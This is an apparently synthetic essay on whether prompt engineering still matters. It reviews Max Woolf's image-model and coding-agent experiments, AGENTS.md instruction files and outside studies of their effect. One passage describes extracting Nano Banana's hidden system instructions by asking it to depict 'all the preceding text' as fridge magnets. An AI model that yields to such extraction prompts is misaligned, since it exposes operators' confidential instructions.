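Others expect models to improve until careful prompts are unnecessary. Brainlabs quotes Sam Altman as saying "we won't be doing prompt engineering in 5 years". Vasudev Lal, a researcher at Intel Labs, told IEEE Spectrum that the need for expert prompts looked more like a bug than a feature, and that the odd effects of wording should disappear as models improve.

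Woolf is mainly answering this view, and his argument works better against Altman's version than Lal's. A model can become less sensitive to special phrases, as Lal predicted, and still lack the information to tell whether a user wants the fastest program or the most readable one. Better models may guess well when most people want the same thing, but a user who wants something unusual has to say so or provide that information another way.

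In *Prompt Engineering Isn't Dead. Your Requirements Just Got Promoted*, Lema (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Lema argues that people no longer need to manage the model with lines such as "You are a copywriting expert", but that stating their own requirements matters more than before.

Waiting for a better model is also less attractive when that model costs much more to run. In August 2026, Willison quoted the writer Drew Breunig, who recalled that improving the material given to a coding model used to feel like a waste of time, because the next model would hide most of the problems at the same price or less. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable, which was better but so expensive that Breunig and others began to think about which model should do which work.

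### Prompts written by software

Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi, of the cloud-computing company VMware, had a different reason for giving up on handwritten prompts. IEEE Spectrum reported that they tested 60 combinations of prompts on each of three open models, using school mathematics problems. No wording helped consistently. Even asking for step-by-step reasoning, which often improves answers, sometimes made the results worse.

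They then used software that generates prompts, scores the results and keeps improving the wording. Its prompts beat the best handwritten one in almost every case and took a couple of hours to produce instead of several days. One successful prompt asked the model to plot a course through turbulence, in the style of *Star Trek*. Battle concluded that people should develop a way of scoring the output and leave the wording to the software.

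Lal's team did something similar for images. They trained a model to expand simple prompts into expert ones, then trained it further to raise the pictures' scores on PickScore, an automatic rating system. Its prompts outscored those of human experts, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the team had trained the model to do well on that measure.

Willison objected that finding a good score is itself one of the hardest problems in generative AI. In Woolf's coding experiment, for example, software that ranked the programs from the explicit conversation on speed alone would have chosen the 100-times-faster program, which gave the wrong answer. A check for correctness would be easy to add for the digit-sum problem, but scoring the quality of a BuzzFeed description would be much harder.

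Woolf's argument is a good reason to state requirements clearly, but it doesn't refute Battle's, because software might still find a better way to phrase those requirements. Woolf wants to use tests to decide which prompts work, so he would have little reason to prefer his own wording if a program's did better in a fair comparison.

### Context over phrasing

In *I don't care about your magic prompts*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to the idea that people should collect perfect prompts. He thinks being good with AI means knowing what models can do, when to start a new conversation and how closely to check the results. When he has a bug to fix, he quickly types a request for help and spends "much more time making sure the model has all the relevant context". He accepts that small changes in wording can make a surprising difference, but doubts that a stock prompt would do better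 than one written for the situation.

Goedecke makes an exception for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He wrote in a companion post that prompt quality matters a lot for them.

Choosing and arranging the material a model receives is now called "context engineering". C# Corner's *Prompt Engineering Never Dies* lists it among several labels that people have announced as successors to prompt engineering, and argues that they all still depend on prompting. Whether they do depends partly on how "prompt" is defined. If a prompt is all the text given to a model, then adding a document changes the prompt just as rewording a sentence does.

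Goedecke's claim about where to spend effort is still substantive, and Woolf's work at BuzzFeed fits it well. The instructions in his system prompts were a sentence or so long, with no threats or promised tips. Most of the text was the category scheme or the style guide. Without the guide, the model could not have reliably answered even a perfectly worded question about BuzzFeed's rules on dashes.

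## Image prompts and instruction files for coding agents (late 2025 to 2026)

In November 2025, three years after his Stable Diffusion grids, Woolf published another long test of image prompts, this time using Google's Nano Banana (officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), which had come out that August. He wanted to know how well the model followed a long list of specific requirements, and wrote that he cared little which model ranked highest for looks.

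### Why Nano Banana can follow long prompts

Woolf credited the model's text encoder. The original Stable Diffusion used CLIP, an encoder that accepts only 77 tokens, or a couple of sentences. Some newer image models use T5, which accepts 512. Nano Banana, which Google built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepts 32,768.

Woolf thought Gemini's training also helped. A model that writes code has to be trained on many files in JSON and in Markdown, a plain-text format with headings and dashed lists, so a prompt written as a list of rules should resemble its training data. This is plausible, but Woolf did not compare the same requirements written as a list and as ordinary sentences.

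### Three kittens as a checklist

Woolf's main test was a prompt of about 170 words asking for an image of three kittens. A viewer can check most of its requirements by looking at the picture.

| Requirement | Can a viewer check it? |
|---|---|
| Left kitten: black-and-silver fur, blue denim overalls, blue denim baseball hat | Yes |
| Middle kitten: white-and-gold fur, long gold goatee, golden monocle | Yes |
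| Right kitten: reddish-purple and bright green fur (given as colour codes), San Francisco Giants jersey | Yes, and software could measure the colours |
| Each kitten's eyes in two different colours, matching its fur | Yes |
| All lying prone and facing the camera | Yes |
| All placed by the "rule of thirds" | Roughly, with a grid over the picture |
| On a bed in a multimillion-dollar Victorian mansion | The bed, but not the price |
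| A Pulitzer Prize-winning *New York Times* cover photo in soft 3 p.m. light | Mostly a matter of taste |
| No text, watermarks or overlaid lines | Yes, if lettering on the jersey doesn't count |

Woolf reported that Nano Banana followed every rule. When he gave ChatGPT the same prompt, only the middle kitten had two different-coloured eyes, and the colours were wrong.

He showed one picture from each model. He also used ChatGPT's app rather than the API because he was unwilling to provide the identification OpenAI wanted. The test is weak evidence about context length. The prompt is too long for CLIP but would probably fit within T5's 512 tokens, so a larger limit can't explain any advantage Nano Banana has over a T5 model here.

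Even a simple requirement can be ambiguous. In the same post, Woolf gave Nano Banana a picture of a skull-shaped pancake and asked for five changes at once, including a strawberry in the left eye socket and a blackberry in the right. He counted all five as correct, but readers then pointed out that left and right depend on whether you use the viewer's perspective or the skull's.

### Turning an illustration into a photo

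Woolf also wrote a roughly 2,600-token description of a man who was equal parts paladin, pirate and Starbucks barista, and asked for a photo of him for a *Vanity Fair* cover profile. Nano Banana got most of the details right but produced an illustration. Woolf found that this usually happened with fantasy characters, even when he named a different magazine or added "do not generate a digital illustration".

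Woolf solved this by describing a physical scene. In the new prompt, the man stood in a real place, turned 20 degrees, with his whole body in view. Woolf also specified a Canon EOS 90D camera, natural light and natural depth of field. The resulting picture looked much more like a photograph, and the man's breastplate even reflected the photographer.

Woolf reasoned that an illustration could not easily satisfy all these conditions at once. Naming a camera model may also make a photograph more likely, if text that names one mostly accompanies photographs. Woolf added the conditions at the same time and did not report how often the new prompt worked, so it is unclear which ones mattered.

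### Failures that a new model fixed

Nano Banana could not redraw Woolf's selfie in the style of Studio Ghibli, and he reported that prompt engineering did not help. A month later, the same prompt worked when he tried it on Nano Banana Pro, which Google had built on the stronger Gemini 3 Pro.

The newer model did worse on Ugly Sonic. It drew the ordinary Sonic when given two pictures of Ugly Sonic, and seventeen pictures did not help. Woolf suspected that the model's compulsory reasoning step was "correcting" an odd request towards what most users would want. This is only one character, but it is better evidence than his January 2025 coding experiment for his argument that newer models drift towards typical output.

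Nano Banana Pro also met factual requirements more reliably than stylistic ones. Woolf asked for a grid of the 64 Pokémon whose official numbers are the first 64 primes, with a drawing style that depended on how many digits the number had. He checked the numbers by hand and found them all correct. But he had asked for the Pokémon with three-digit numbers to look like Japanese woodblock prints, and only the backgrounds came close.

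Woolf published his prompts so that others could rerun them. Willison tried the skull pancake prompt on Nano Banana Pro and got the pancake it described, with blueberries on top and maple syrup dripping down.

### Capitals and threats

Woolf's image prompts use many capitalized words, such as MUST, NEVER and EXACTLY. In the November post he wrote that capitals improve adherence for both text and images, and that threats tend to as well. In February 2026 he wrote that capitals were "still effective". He reported no controlled test of either claim, and his 2024 study of threats had been inconclusive.

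He did find signs that Google's own engineers use both. When he asked Nano Banana to show all the preceding text in fridge magnets, the picture seemed to reveal hidden instructions that banned certain buzzwords and added "YOU WILL BE PENALIZED FOR USING THEM". If the text is genuine, someone at Google thought the threat was worth including, but that doesn't show it works.

Capitals can't have helped with CLIP, because its encoder ignores capitalization. Whether they help with Nano Banana is an open question, but it is easy to test. Woolf could send the kitten prompt 100 times with capitals and 100 times without, then count how many requirements each picture met.

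### Rules for coding agents

In February 2026, Woolf said he had changed his mind about coding agents, which write, run and revise code with little human intervention. He had considered them unpredictable and expensive until he tried Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

He began with an AGENTS.md file, a set of standing rules that an agent reads when it works on a project. According to its website, AGENTS.md, the format is a "README for agents" used by more than 60,000 open-source projects. Woolf noted that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, required the name CLAUDE.md instead. Van der Lee (2026) writes in *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow* that Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md.

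Woolf had Opus write the first version of the instruction file, with the more important rules in capitals, and then added his own preferences. The agent had to use the Python library polars for tables of data instead of the more common pandas. It could not use emoji or write comments that repeated what the code did. Most of the rules were about how the agent should work rather than what it should do, and he added one whenever he saw something he disliked. He reported that Opus followed them all, and that it was "very evident" when he had forgotten to include the file.

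He then had Opus adapt the rules to Rust, a language known for fast programs. The January 2025 system prompt had defined "fully optimized" code in general terms and left Claude to judge whether its code qualified. The Rust rules list specific practices to avoid, such as needlessly copying data or using code that bypasses the language's memory checks. The agent also has to run clippy, a program that flags common faults in Rust code, after each major change, which gives it a check independent of its own judgment.

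### Detailed task specifications

Woolf wrote a separate requirements file for each large task. He thought Anthropic's sample prompts were too open-ended, because an agent "cannot read minds and behaves as a literal genie".

His first test was a script to collect data about the videos on a YouTube channel. He specified the library, ruled out Google's own, and named two columns the database had to contain. The script worked the first time, but it printed his secret API key in its log. He had not forbidden this, so he added a rule against it.

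In another project, Woolf's specification caused the fault. He wanted a program that turns icons into images, and required it to use a text renderer called fontdue because he remembered that it was the fastest. The agent used it, and large icons came out with straight edges instead of curves because fontdue gains its speed by drawing curves only partially. Woolf asked Opus to investigate and suggested another renderer, which solved the problem.

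### Optimizing towards a target

Woolf gave the agents numerical targets for a set of machine-learning programs in Rust. OpenAI's Codex had to cut the benchmarks' running time to 60% of the original, and then Opus had to do the same again. Opus then had to make each program's results match those of an established program as closely as possible, without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%. Woolf also told the agents not to tailor the code to the benchmarks.

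The comparison with an established program checks correctness in a way the January 2025 prompt did not. The target was less clear. Woolf described 60% as 1.4 times faster in his account of an earlier version of the sequence, but a program that takes 60% of the time is about 1.67 times as fast.

On Woolf's MacBook Pro, the new version of UMAP, a method for plotting data with many variables, ran 9 to 30 times as fast as the usual Python version. The new version of HDBSCAN, which sorts data into clusters, ran 3 to 10 times as fast as its Python counterpart. A third program, which learns from data to make predictions, trained 24 to 42 times as fast as the popular library XGBoost.

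Woolf had not yet released these three programs, so readers could not check the timings. He did release nndex, which finds the most similar items in a collection. He reported that it ran single searches 1 to 5 times as fast as numpy on a Mac, but that numpy was still faster on Windows and Linux.

Woolf did not run the same projects with a vague request or without his AGENTS.md file, so these results show what agents could do with detailed instructions and numeric targets, but not how much the instructions contributed.

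### The file or the model

Woolf wrote that it would not surprise him if the file were the main difference between people who get good results from agents and people who get bad ones. His own experience can't settle this, because the file wasn't the only thing that changed. He got poor results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, before he had looked into such files, and good results from Opus 4.5, with the file and more elaborate prompts.

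The improvement may have come from the model. Woolf noted that many other people reported a similar jump from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, and few of them can have been using his rules. He also called Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than the coding models of a few months earlier. To separate the two explanations, he would have had to test both models on the same tasks, with and without the file.

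### Outside tests of instruction files

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested agents using four models, with and without instruction files. They counted a task as solved if the finished code passed all its tests. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, the developers' own instruction files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%. Agent-generated files lowered it by 2% on those tasks and by 0.5% on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established benchmark. None of these differences was statistically significant. Agent-generated files raised costs by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

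Woolf's file falls between the two kinds because Opus drafted it and he revised it. Claude Code, the agent he adopted, was the only one the developers' files did not help.

But the agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Woolf's file also requires uv. The success rate doesn't measure whether agents obey such rules, because code that uses pandas or contains emoji can pass the same tests as code that follows Woolf's preferences. In the Hacker News discussion of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, the user vidarh objected that the study had not measured code quality, and described using CLAUDE.md to prevent mistakes that would need cleaning up later.

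*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no clear benefit from the files with newer models. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. Khatri examined several near misses and concluded that the agents failed because of faulty design or coding, not because they lacked facts about the project.

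One of Khatri's files did seem to change how Claude worked. It included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished almost a quarter sooner. This comparison covered only five tasks.

The largest test comes from Chilcher, an engineer at the web-hosting company GoDaddy. *What an Effective AI Coding Prompt Actually Looks Like* reports more than 212,000 runs of Claude models in four programming languages. In the original Python runs, no set of instructions consistently beat an empty prompt, and longer instructions tended to go with worse code. That finding doesn't extend to all the runs. For example, telling the model to reason step by step helped in Go and C#, though it hurt in Python.

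Chilcher blames generic advice about good code, which the model already knows, and recommends describing the project's structure and the team's conventions instead. Woolf's preference for polars is such a convention, whereas a general demand for efficient code is closer to generic advice. Following a user's own preferences would earn no credit in the quality score unless the score included them. Chilcher also found that encouragement helped and high-pressure urgency backfired, which is a reason to test Woolf's threats before copying them.

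### Advice to write less

In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Older models had needed strict rules to avoid bad mistakes, but the rules were sometimes wrong for a particular user and could contradict other instructions. For example, the old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, whereas the new one tells it to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

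A newer Claude model might therefore no longer need Woolf's rule against redundant comments, at least in a project that already has a consistent style. He would still have to specify that he wants polars in a new project. Anthropic also recommends keeping CLAUDE.md short and using it mainly for a project's peculiarities. Its evaluations measured coding performance, so they can't establish whether a user with unusual tastes would be equally happy with the shorter prompt.

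Willison picked out similar advice from a conversation he hosted with two members of the Claude Code team, who suggested letting Fable, and to some extent Opus, use its own judgement.

The head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, went further in an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*. He said experienced engineers often specify too much, and the skill is now in setting the model a hard task and giving it a way to check its work. In his example, he asked Claude to rewrite a desktop app in another programming language. The prompt was short, but it told Claude to compare screenshots of the old and new versions pixel by pixel and not to stop until it had finished.

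Cherny's screenshots and Woolf's comparison with an established program both give the agent a result to match. Cherny also recommends experimenting to find out where the model struggles. Cherny and Woolf disagree about how much of the method to dictate, and Woolf's trouble with fontdue is a good example of what Cherny warns against.

Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* still tells users to state exactly what they want and not assume the model will infer it. Users can follow this advice with a shorter prompt if they concentrate on requirements the model can't work out for itself. Van der Lee favors short instruction files because the user pays for every line in every session. He also recommends backing up the rules with automatic checks, because agents sometimes ignore them.

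Woolf has since moved on to newer models. In *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, Woolf (2026) praises OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and describes paying $100 a month for Codex. In that July post and a May post about model rankings, he does not test whether newer models still benefit from the long files he wrote for Opus 4.5.
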